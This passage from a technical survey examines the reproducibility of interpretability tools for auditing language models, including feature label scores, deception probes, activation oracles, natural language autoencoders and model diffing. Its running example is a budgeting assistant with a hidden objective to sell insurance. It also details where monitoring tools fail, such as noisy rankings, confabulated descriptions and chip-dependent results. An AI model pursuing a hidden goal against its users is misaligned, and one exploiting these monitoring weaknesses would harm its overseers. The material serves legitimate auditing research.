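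The results are compatible because Chanin measured an average over 1,000 features, while van der Ben and colleagues measured whether each feature kept its score. Averaging 1,000 scores reduces independent noise by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000.

The same rule gives an estimate of the noise in individual scores. When Chanin kept the features the same, the average had a standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.003, depending on the SAE. Independent noise of about 0.06 to 0.09 per feature would produce that spread. Five runs give only an imprecise estimate, but noise of this size would reorder features whose scores are close together.

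In van der Ben and colleagues' five draws on Pythia-160M, detection scores were stable on average but unreliable for individual features. The average stayed between 0.611 and 0.629, a CV of about 1%, while the ICC for individual features was 0.18. Averaging works less well for simulation and purity because it cancels only independent noise. If a seed raises or lowers every feature's score, the average moves too.

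An average score is useful for comparing two SAEs, but an auditor deciding whether to believe the label of the hesitation feature needs that feature's own score. The auditor can infer almost nothing about how reliable that score is from a CV of 0.5% for the whole SAE.

### What the benchmark can distinguish

The small CV also doesn't mean that the test can identify the better of two SAEs. Chanin calculates that if each SAE is scored once, the scores must differ by at least 0.016 for the gap to be reliable at the 95% level. This threshold is about 3.9 times the standard deviation between runs, because both scores contain noise and the size of that noise is estimated from only five runs. The threshold covers only the noise from repeating the test, and training an SAE with another seed adds more.

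To measure that, Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design that differed in a single setting, using three training seeds for each, and compared them on 34 scores. On nine of the scores, a different variant came out best with each seed. One of the nine measured how well an SAE isolates a misleading association, at the setting researchers normally use. Someone who trained each variant once would have reported a winner that depended largely on the seed.

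If every winner were picked at random from four variants, three seeds would give three different winners 37.5% of the time ((4 × 3 × 2)/4³), or on about 13 of the 34 scores. The actual count was nine, which is not evidence that these scores are worse than random, so Chanin treats it as an illustration. The stronger evidence is that only seven of the 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants from noise, and four of those measured basic properties such as reconstruction error. The autointerpretability score was not among the seven and had two different winners across the three seeds.

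Other scores in the benchmark were less repeatable. One measures whether removing a few features damages recognition of one profession without affecting others, and its CV reached 39% with ten features removed. Some versions of this score also fell as training went on. Chanin also tested several scores on artificial data with known features, and one ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin could not test the autointerpretability score this way because artificial features have no text to describe.

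Chanin also gave the benchmark two damaged SAEs. In the first, each feature was active on its usual texts but had another feature's direction. Its autointerpretability score was 0.790, the same as the intact SAE's, because the test uses only the texts that activate a feature, not its direction. A good label score therefore does not show that removing the hesitation direction would affect how the assistant deals with hesitant customers. The second SAE had random weights and still scored 0.694, which is another reason to compare results with a random baseline.

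### Why keeping the top features amplifies noise

An auditor might decide to read only the features with the best-scoring labels. Suppose two features have true scores of 0.70 and 0.68, and each measurement has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The measured gap then averages 0.02, with a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071. The gap is negative when the noise outweighs the 0.02, which happens with probability

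*P*(wrong order) = Φ(−0.02/0.071) = Φ(−0.28) ≈ 39%

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If there is one place left on the list, the worse feature takes it in 39% of runs. To reduce this to 5%, the auditor would have to average about 34 independent runs.

This can happen even if both scores change only slightly. A change of 0.03 in a feature's score can determine whether the auditor ever sees the feature, just as the same change in an edge's score can determine whether the edge is included in a circuit. The more features score close to the cutoff, the more of them can trade places.

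If two top-ten lists are drawn at random from 250 features, each feature on one list has a 10/250 chance of appearing on the other, so the lists share 10 × 10/250 = 0.4 features on average. About two thirds of such pairs share none. The Jaccard index expected by chance is about 0.4/(20 − 0.4) = 0.02. Two lists that share just one feature have an index of 1/19 = 0.053, which is 2.6 times the chance value.

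Two top-ten lists from different draws shared 0.3 to 1.3 features on average for simulation, detection and purity, according to van der Ben and colleagues' figures for lift. Chance alone would give 0.4 to 0.6. For fuzzing, the lists shared two or three features. When only the wording of the labels changed, the lists for simulation and detection shared seven to nine.

The table uses a simple model to show how reliable scores must be for the top ten features to stay the same. The model assumes 250 features whose true scores and noise are both normally distributed.

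| ICC | Features shared by two top-ten lists |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.75 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 6.2 |

An ICC of 0.75 is good by the usual standard, but fewer than half of the top ten features would reappear. The ICC describes all 250 features, most of which are far from the cutoff. For detection across draws on Pythia-160M, the model predicts slightly less than one shared feature, close to what the researchers found. The model is only a rough guide, because real scores are not normally distributed. For example, when only the wording changed, the detection lists agreed more than the model predicts.

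Ties make detection lists less stable too. With ten passages of each kind and yes-or-no answers, the score can change only in steps of 0.05, and many features therefore get the same score. This may be why two labeling models produced detection scores with an ICC of 0.75 on Pythia-160M while their top-ten lists shared only about one feature.

None of these experiments produced an audit verdict. A different top ten might still lead an auditor to the same hidden objective if several features point to it. The change is more likely to affect an auditor who needs one particular feature, such as the one for hesitation.

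### Why the winners' scores are too high

Selection also inflates the measured scores of the features that make the list. In the example with two features, the higher measured score averages 0.719, but the selected feature's true score averages 0.692, because the worse feature is sometimes selected. The auditor therefore overestimates the selected feature's score by 0.027 on average, even though neither measurement is biased before the comparison.

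The bias grows with the number of candidates. Suppose 250 features all have a true score of 0.70 and noise of 0.05. The highest measured score would be about 0.84, and the top ten would average about 0.81. An auditor who saw only those ten might conclude that the SAE has ten unusually clear features, when all 250 are equally clear. If the auditor scored the ten again on fresh passages, their average would fall to about 0.70.

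If the true scores and the noise are normally distributed, the best estimate of a feature's true score is

average of all features + ICC × (measured score − average of all features)

If the average score is 0.62 and the ICC is 0.18, roughly the figures for detection across draws on Pythia-160M, a feature with a measured score of 0.75 has an expected true score of 0.62 + 0.18 × 0.13 = 0.64. With an ICC of 0.9, it would be 0.74.

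The simplest remedy is to choose the features with one set of passages and report their scores from another. The second set must be independent, since scoring the same passages again would keep much of the luck that put the features on the list. This removes the bias from the reported scores but does not recover good features that bad luck kept off the list. To find those, the auditor can start with a longer list, say the top 50, and score each feature several times before cutting the list to ten.

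Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features by detection, with 100 passages and Llama 70B as the scoring model, cost $588. At that price, scoring 50 features ten times would cost about $3. An auditor who searched thousands of features for suspicious labels would still need a way to limit false discoveries.

### Whether labels hold for other languages and wordings

Sampling more English text can make a label's score more precise, but it cannot show whether the label holds in other languages. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A program can convert text between them without loss, so the script changes while the language, wording and meaning stay the same.

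Karne took 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Claude wrote paraphrases, and native speakers checked and corrected them. Karne then ran the sentences through Gemma-3-27B and a public SAE and recorded which features were active at the last token.

Even a paraphrase in the same language changed some of the active features. An English sentence and its English paraphrase had an average Jaccard index of 0.63, so roughly three quarters of the features stayed active. The index was 0.73 for the two Serbian scripts. It was 0.39 for an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences, so some features seem to respond to meaning across languages.

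To test labels, Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Karne looked up their published labels and used a language model to discard any that described grammar, spelling or language rather than content. If the label is right, the feature should also be active on other versions of the sentence. The miss rate is

misses / (number of pairs of a feature and a sentence)

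where a miss is a pair in which the feature is inactive on the new version.

Features missed a meaning up to four times as often when it was expressed in Serbian as when it was paraphrased in English. They also missed Serbian text up to 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin script. The gap between languages was larger in later layers. The labels did not indicate which features would fail. Labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite gave the same pattern, so the choice of labeling model does not explain it.

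The factor of four is probably too high as a general estimate. Karne chose features that were active on the English and Russian versions, which makes misses in those languages less likely, and describes the size of the gap between languages as an upper bound. This does not affect the comparison between scripts, because Karne did not use either Serbian version to select features. The test also covered only the last token, so a feature active only earlier in the sentence would count as a miss.

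The failures come from the features more than from the wording of the labels. When Karne included the features that the language model had discarded, the miss rates barely changed. A label such as "overcoming a customer's hesitation" may describe the concept correctly but omit that the feature is active less often in Serbian. A more careful label could warn the auditor about this, but it would not make the feature activate more often.

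The analyst chooses which languages appear in the labeling text. If the auditor of the budgeting assistant uses only English passages, ten draws may all produce the same label and similar scores. If the hesitation feature is then inactive in a conversation with a Serbian customer, the auditor should check that it is active on Serbian passages that clearly express hesitation before treating its inactivity as evidence that the assistant did not represent the customer's reluctance.

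## Probes and models that describe activations

Auditors can also read activations without a dictionary of features. A probe returns a number, such as the estimated probability that a response is deceptive. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders are language models trained to describe activations in text. A simple probe depends mostly on its training data and settings, whereas a model that describes activations can also give different answers to the same question.

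### Why the seed matters little for a simple probe

The simplest common probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in an activation vector *x* by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

Suppose the auditor of the budgeting assistant has 200 honest and 200 deceptive responses. Training looks for the weights that minimize

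loss = average of −log(probability given to the correct label) + *λ*‖*w*‖²

where the last term penalizes large weights. This loss is convex, which means it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. If training runs long enough, it reaches the same weights from any starting point. An SAE's loss, by contrast, has many local optima.

There are exceptions. Activation vectors have thousands of dimensions, so some set of weights will usually separate 400 examples perfectly. Without the penalty, scaling up those weights would always reduce the loss further, and the result would depend on when training stopped. Probes with hidden layers do not have a convex loss.

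Even with a convex loss, a different random sample of 400 responses changes the loss function and where its minimum lies. Chance also affects the split of the data into training and test sets, and any threshold the auditor sets using those data.

Seed tests of probes therefore measure different things. *SpanUQ* (2026) uses a probe to find uncertain passages in a model's text, and reports training it with five seeds and testing it on the same passages each time. The standard deviation of the probe's AUC across seeds was at most 0.017. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

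In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studies probes for correct answers, the seeds also determined the data split. The standard deviation across seeds was still below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models, but it reached about 0.20 for some probes trained on one dataset and tested on another. Auditors often have to train a probe on one dataset and use it on another, because they rarely have labeled examples of the behavior they are looking for.

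Small test sets add noise too. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports syntax probe accuracies of 60%, 48% and 63% for one Gemma model across three training seeds. All the published accuracies are multiples of 1/48, so the test set probably had 48 items, which would make the gap between the best and worst seeds seven items.

### The choice of prompts for a deception probe

Analysts' choices can matter far more than the seed. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied probes for deception in Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling it to be either honest or deceptive, and used the same factual statement as the model's response under both prompts. They then trained a logistic regression on the resulting activations to predict which prompt the model had received.

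They trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of four settings and calculated how much of the variance in AUC each setting explained. They then repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Setting | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training dataset | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Which tokens to use | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% | 18.4% |

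Analysts choose all four settings, so the 70.6% reflects their choices rather than random variation. The unexplained share is not a pure measure of random variation, because it can include interactions between settings. The percentages also depend on the options tested. The Gemma experiment covered only three layers, and layers might have accounted for a larger share if it had covered a wider range.

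The wording of the training prompts can determine whether a probe does better than chance. On a set of responses in which models lied under pressure about facts they knew, a probe trained with generic prompts had an AUC of 0.374, worse than guessing, while one trained with prompts about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697.

An auditor who does not know what kind of deception to expect could train several probes and keep the best, but which one scores best depends partly on the examples used to compare them. Natarajan and colleagues randomly split each evaluation dataset in half, chose the best of 16 probes on one half, and ranked all 16 on the other. Over ten random splits per dataset, the chosen probe ranked first on the second half in 45% of cases and in the top three in 67%. A randomly chosen probe would rank first about 6% of the time, so this selection method was much more reliable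 than chance, but another probe usually did better on the second half.

### Stable rankings with unstable false alarms

A probe's AUC can stay almost the same across seeds while the number of responses it flags changes a lot. In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that reads a model's activations token by token and estimates whether the response is harmful. The detector is a small recurrent network, so its loss is not convex. It uses a codebook of 800 recurring activation patterns learned beforehand.

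The detector was trained with three seeds and tested on the same responses each time. For Qwen3-8B on the S-Eval benchmark, the AUC averaged 0.984 with a standard deviation of 0.0008. The false-positive rate, the share of safe responses that the detector flags, averaged 6.1% with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. The published figures imply rates of 8.8%, 6.2% and 3.2% for the three seeds, or 41, 29 and 15 of the 467 safe responses.

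The false-positive rate can change while the AUC stays the same, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three safe responses score 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45, and two harmful ones score 0.70 and 0.90. If every score is 0.1 higher with another seed, the order and the AUC stay the same. But the third safe response now scores 0.55, above the detector's threshold of 0.5, so the false-positive rate rises from zero to one in three.

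The seeds changed the split between training and validation data and the randomness in training the detector. Every run used the codebook and training settings from the first seed, so rebuilding the whole system with new seeds could produce more variation. The false-positive rate was more stable for Llama-3.1-8B on the same benchmark, averaging 2.7% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

An auditor can reduce this problem by setting a separate threshold for each trained detector, for example at the score that 5% of held-out safe responses exceed. With 200 such responses, the actual false-positive rate would still have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

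### When rounding changes the text

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested whether probes are sensitive to rounding. Khatri trained 768 probes on activations from three language models, then ran them on activations computed with other batch sizes (the number of texts processed together) and number formats. At the end of the prompt, where the text was still the same in every run, only 0.076% of the probes' classifications changed.

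Once the models began generating text, rounding made some of the texts diverge. In a common 16-bit format, two runs that differed only in batch size had diverged by the 20th token in 25% of cases. Where the tokens differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% where they matched. Most of the instability therefore came from changes in the text rather than from the probe.

Most of these changes did not show up in accuracy. If five verdicts change from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though ten verdicts changed. Khatri found that changes in accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine. Retraining the probes with the same seed reproduced every accuracy exactly, but Khatri did not try other seeds.

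### Models that put activations into words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe how a common design works:

1. The model under study reads a prompt, and a program records its activations at the last ten tokens.
2. The oracle receives ten placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "What is the secret word?"
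3. At an early layer, the program adds each recorded activation *h* to the oracle's own activation *r* at the matching placeholder, after rescaling *h* to the length of *r*. The result is *r* + ‖*r*‖ × *h*/‖*h*‖.
4. The oracle writes an answer.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a text *z*, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training minimizes the average of

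‖*h* − reconstruction from *z*‖²

Both models first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the texts that produced the activations. Later training does not require anyone to supply correct descriptions.

Oracles and verbalizers usually generate text by sampling, so they can give different answers about the same activations. Suppose an oracle is given the budgeting assistant's activations and outputs "sell insurance" in 60% of samples and "help the user save" in 40%. An auditor who queries it only once sees one of these answers and has no indication that the other was possible.

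The training seed of the oracle or verbalizer is another source of variation. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that their ranking of training recipes was stable across seeds. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a method for reducing invented details improved the average score for the gist of a description by 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010 across five seeds. Like label scores, both results are averages over many activations, so they do not show how stable individual answers are.

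The choice of layer can matter more for an oracle than it did for deception probes. One of Torrielli and colleagues' oracles named the secret word 41% of the time when given activations from three quarters of the way through the model, and 6% of the time when given activations from halfway through.

On yes-or-no questions, too, an oracle can rank examples well but classify them poorly at a fixed threshold. Bauer and colleagues found that some oracles tend to answer "no" whatever the question. On a sycophancy detection test, one such oracle had an accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. But its probability of answering "yes" was usually higher when "yes" was correct, giving an AUC of 0.83.

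### Agreement as a measure of confidence

If an auditor samples many answers, the share that agree could serve as a confidence score. Torrielli and colleagues tested this method and four others on models trained to give hints about a secret word without naming it. An oracle had to name the word from the activations alone. The tests covered four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters, 20 secret words, 100 prompts and three wordings of the question, or 6,000 cases for each oracle and method.

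A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, the researchers sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and computed

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

They also computed an AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The table gives the range across the four oracles.

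| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the written answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" when asked about confidence | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
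| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

The confidence scores that the oracles wrote were useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was more confident on average when it was wrong than when it was right. When the oracles had to write their answers freely, agreement was the most dependable of the other methods, because its highest calibration error on any oracle was lower than theirs. Some of those methods did have lower errors than agreement on particular oracles.

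Agreement depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the samples are. At a temperature of 0.3, the smallest oracle's samples agreed far more often than they were right, with a calibration error of 0.33. At 1.0, the error was 0.06, although accuracy was slightly lower. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 depending on the oracle, and testing on five secret words with known answers was enough to choose it. An auditor therefore can't treat agreement among 18 of 20 samples as a 90% chance of being right without first testing that oracle at that temperature.

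Scoring the 20 candidate words directly gave higher accuracy than free-text answers and separated right from wrong answers better. The oracles' free-text answers were often a generic word such as "secret" or "password", but in a third to a half of these cases the oracle still gave the true word the highest score.

An auditor looking for an unknown hidden objective has no such list. The auditor of the budgeting assistant could write one with entries such as "sell insurance", "promote loans" and "no hidden aim", but the entries' scores always add up to 100%. If the true objective is missing from the list, a wrong entry may still get a high score.

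### Why agreement does not rule out a consistent error

Agreement estimates how likely the oracle is to repeat an answer (reliability), not how likely the answer is to be true (validity). If an oracle gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.9, there is a 96% chance that at least 16 of 20 samples will agree on it. Taking 200 samples would only measure the 0.9 more precisely.

Bauer and colleagues found that a strict agreement rule can make answers much more accurate but discard most cases. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Per 100 cases, the rule left about 18 correct answers and one wrong answer.

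Errors can be much more consistent than this. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked ordinary language models factual questions and collected the wrong answers to which the models had assigned at least 95% probability. They then sampled ten new answers to each question. In instruction-tuned models, 68.4% of these errors recurred as the same false answer. Some repetition was to be expected because the researchers had selected high-probability errors.

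They also tested a measure of how much the sampled answers vary in meaning. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.78 for models without instruction tuning, but 0.51, barely better than guessing, for instruction-tuned models. Torrielli and colleagues' oracles are also built from instruction-tuned models, yet agreement worked fairly well for them. One reason may be the task, since their oracles' errors were mostly generic words. An oracle that wrongly but consistently described the budgeting assistant's aim as "help the user save" would be harder to catch.

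### Invented details in natural language autoencoders

NLAs often confabulate, stating specific details that are false. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split NLA descriptions into claims and check each one against the text the studied model had read. For the four NLAs Anthropic has released for open models, the text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims.

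They also retrained NLAs for three models and followed them through training. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful for answering questions about the text but contained more unsupported claims and writing defects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that NLAs for Claude models made false claims at a substantial but roughly constant rate during training.

Usefulness and confabulation can rise together partly because the training objective rewards any wording that helps the reconstructor recover the activation, whether or not the wording is true. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA instead offered three other names, including "Tracy Ellzell", which may have helped the reconstructor because it resembles the real name. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that a good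 reconstruction shows only that a description carries enough information to recreate the activation.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) tested this more directly by first training an NLA on false statements about each text, written by Claude, instead of accurate summaries. After full training, this NLA explained 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for a normal one, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Sampling it repeatedly would mostly produce more false claims, and its reconstruction score would do little to reveal this. The normal NLA was also unreliable, with only 7.6% of its claims plausible at the end of training.

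Zhang and Turner used a small model and a small dataset. They cite much better figures for Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, where 64% of claims about a text's theme and 24% of claims about details were plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results also support Anthropic's practice of trusting claims that recur across tokens. However, the descriptions can share an error because they all come from the same verbalizer and nearly the same text.

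Lek and colleagues propose a partial remedy, Flow-NLA, which rewards descriptions that help a model remove noise from the activation. On Gemma-3-12B, it reduced the share of unsupported claims from 78% to 61%, while usefulness stayed about the same. The other two models also improved.

All these checks compare claims with the text that the model read. But an auditor mainly wants to know what the model represents without writing it down, and the checks could count a true claim about that as unsupported. To test such a claim, the auditor needs evidence that does not come from the same verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated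 into English while their responses were still in the original language.

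## Reruns of the audited model's own training

Suppose the auditor finds that the budgeting assistant has a hidden objective. The company made the assistant by training a general-purpose model on transcripts from its sales team, and it now wants to know whether that training is to blame. The auditor could make two different claims:

- This checkpoint (a saved set of weights) has a hidden objective.
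- This way of training produces models with a hidden objective.

Randomness in the assistant's own training matters only for the second claim. The auditor examines weights that already exist, so a hidden objective in them is real regardless of how it arose. But the same training with a different seed might have produced an assistant without a hidden objective.

### A checkpoint as one sample from a recipe

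*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) defines a model recipe as the base model, data, procedure, software and everything else that determines the result of training, except the random draws. A checkpoint is one sample from a recipe. The same procedure on new data counts as a new recipe.

Results from a single training run can be misleading. Choi and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa-large 59 times to detect invented answers. The average score was 0.88, well above the 0.70 they required, but 12 runs scored below 0.70, and several of those did little better than guessing. Developers rarely report this kind of variation. Of 198 randomly chosen descriptions of popular fine-tuned models, only three included results from more than one training run.

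Safety findings can also depend on the training run. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently across seeds. A researcher who trained one copy of each model could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the training recipe.

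The variation between reruns is sometimes small. *PolyPythias* (2025) trained models of five sizes with ten pretraining seeds each and describes training as largely stable, with some exceptions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports close agreement among five reruns, though any two of them shared over 80% of their training documents. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), by contrast, the variance between training runs was about twice the variance from the choice of test questions, and an ordinary error bar covers only the variance from test questions.

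If the company plans to retrain the assistant regularly, it needs to know how often the training recipe fails. With a failure rate of 10%, the chance that 22 independent runs all succeed is 0.9²², or 9.8%. So 22 clean runs are enough to claim, with 90% confidence, that at most 10% of runs fail. To claim with 99% confidence that at most 1% fail, the company would need 459 clean runs and would have to audit each one.

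### Model diffing

Model diffing compares a model before and after further training and attributes the differences to that training. One tool is the crosscoder, which *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) describes as a dictionary of features shared by the two models. Another method, from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, fine-tunes one SAE on different combinations of models and data and tracks how its features change.

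Anthropic uses model diffing in audits before release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on how the model's internal representations changed during training. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the researchers found that features related to evaluations became active more often as training went on. A system card Anthropic published in February 2026 also has a section on model diffing.

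A diff between two checkpoints includes both changes that the training recipe produces every time and changes that happened by chance in that run. Researchers need to repeat the training to tell them apart.

### The co-activation graph and the rerun band

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, repeatedly trained the small language model Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions. They compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer one answer over another. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, which here rewarded correct answers.

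To compare two models, they built a co-activation graph for each:

1. They ran the model on 500 texts and recorded its activations at the last token, at layers 14 and 22.
2. They used a published SAE for each layer to convert the activations into feature strengths.
3. For each pair of features, one from each layer, they multiplied the two strengths and averaged the product over the texts. (For each text, they counted only the 2,000 largest products.)
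4. They kept the 10,000 pairs with the highest averages as the graph's edges.

The distance between two graphs is 1 minus the Jaccard index of their edges. Chen and colleagues used the same two SAEs throughout, both from the base model (the model before the further training), so variation in SAE seeds could not make two graphs differ.

They then repeated each kind of training with new seeds and measured the distance between every pair of reruns. Four reruns give six distances, and the range of these distances is the rerun band. A trained model falls outside the band if it is farther from the base than any two reruns are from each other.

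| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

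The first row compares four reruns and an original SFT run with the base. SFT replaced about 300 of the 10,000 edges, while two SFT runs differed in about 180. Much of what an auditor would see in a single diff is therefore specific to that run, but the effect of SFT is clearly larger than the variation between runs. This result also held for Llama-3.1-8B, for training that updated all the weights instead of a small added set, and for four other ways of measuring the distance.

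SFT used only 900 examples of one task. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studies the traces that such narrow training leaves in a model's activations, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect they found may be such a trace. SFT on more varied data might therefore have a smaller effect.

The DPO models are at the edge of their band. Their average distance from the base hardly changed with longer training (0.033, 0.033 and 0.034), and the number of models outside the band went from three to one and back to three. At 29 steps, the count ranged from zero to three depending on how the researchers measured distance. The DPO reruns also used the same example order. When Chen and colleagues repeated the 29-step runs with shuffled data, none of the four fell outside the band. These results do not support a claim that DPO changed the graph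 more than a rerun would, or that more steps had a larger effect.

The GRPO-trained model did not stand out from its reruns, although it had learned its task, with accuracy rising from 53% to about 89% on 100 test questions. The spread of the GRPO reruns is only a rough basis for comparison, because the runs differed in length and one used a different reward.

### How hardware changed a conclusion

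Chen and colleagues had originally reported a different pattern for DPO. None of the four models fell outside the band at 12 steps, two did at 29, and all four did at 60. The team took this to mean that DPO's effect depended on the amount of training.

They later found that they had built the base model's graph on an L40S graphics processor and the DPO models' graphs on A100 and H100 chips. When they rebuilt the base graph on the newer type of chip, using the same model, texts, SAEs and code, it was 0.037 away from the original, about the same as the distance between two training runs.

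To find the cause, they rebuilt four of the old graphs on the types of chip they had first used, and each one matched the original exactly, so the difference came from the chip design, not from random variation between runs of the program. After they built every graph on an H200, the counts changed from 0, 2 and 4 to 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew their earlier conclusion. The SFT result did not change.

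The likely reason is rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the order of additions matters more when a computer stores fewer digits. In the 16-bit format BF16, for example, the numbers just above 256 are spaced 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Chen and colleagues suspect that rounding differences between chips reordered edges near the cutoff of 10,000.

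More training runs would not have solved this problem, because every run would still have been compared with the same mismatched base graph. Chen and colleagues recommend building all the graphs for a comparison on one type of chip and recording the type. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes a more general solution of restricting the arithmetic so that different chips give identical results. It cites tests by Yuan and colleagues in which one model's accuracy on a math competition varied by up to 9% across 12 hardware and batch-size settings.

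Rounding can affect training too. When Chen and colleagues trained a DPO model twice with the same seed and data on the same machine, the runs agreed for five steps and then diverged. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that the prompts a model fails to refuse depend far more on its particular pretraining run than on its data. They also found that rerunning with the same seed is almost like starting a new run.

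### Why the number of reruns limits the p-value

The original SFT model's distance from the base was 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns, but with only four reruns, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.20.

Calculating a p-value requires assuming that training changes the graph no more than a rerun does. Under this assumption, the base is like one more run, and the five models are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change any probabilities. The strongest possible evidence against the assumption is a base that is farther from every rerun than any two reruns are from each other.

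Only one model in a group can be the odd one out. If models A and C both were, then for any third model G, A would have to be farther from G than C is, and C would have to be farther from G than A is, which is impossible.

Each of the five models is equally likely to be the odd one out, so the chance that it is the base is at most one in five. For *k* reruns, the lowest possible p-value is

*p* = 1/(*k* + 1)

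This gives 0.20 for four reruns, and reaching 0.05 takes 19. A larger effect does not help, because the argument uses only the order of the distances. The larger number of pairs does not help either, because they all come from the same *k* runs. Chen and colleagues later made 20 SFT reruns, which give 190 pairs. All 20 models were outside the band, for a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048.

The p-value from the test against randomized networks has the same kind of lower limit, set by the number of randomized copies. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many programs nevertheless report p-values of zero for such tests.

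Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. At 29 steps, all four SFT models were farther from the base than all four DPO models. There are 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, and only two of them separate the runs completely, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. Chen and colleagues calculated this p-value after seeing the data. The comparison is also between whole recipes, which used different data and learning rates that differed tenfold. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of misalignment with four or five runs per condition, the lowest possible p-value was 0.008.

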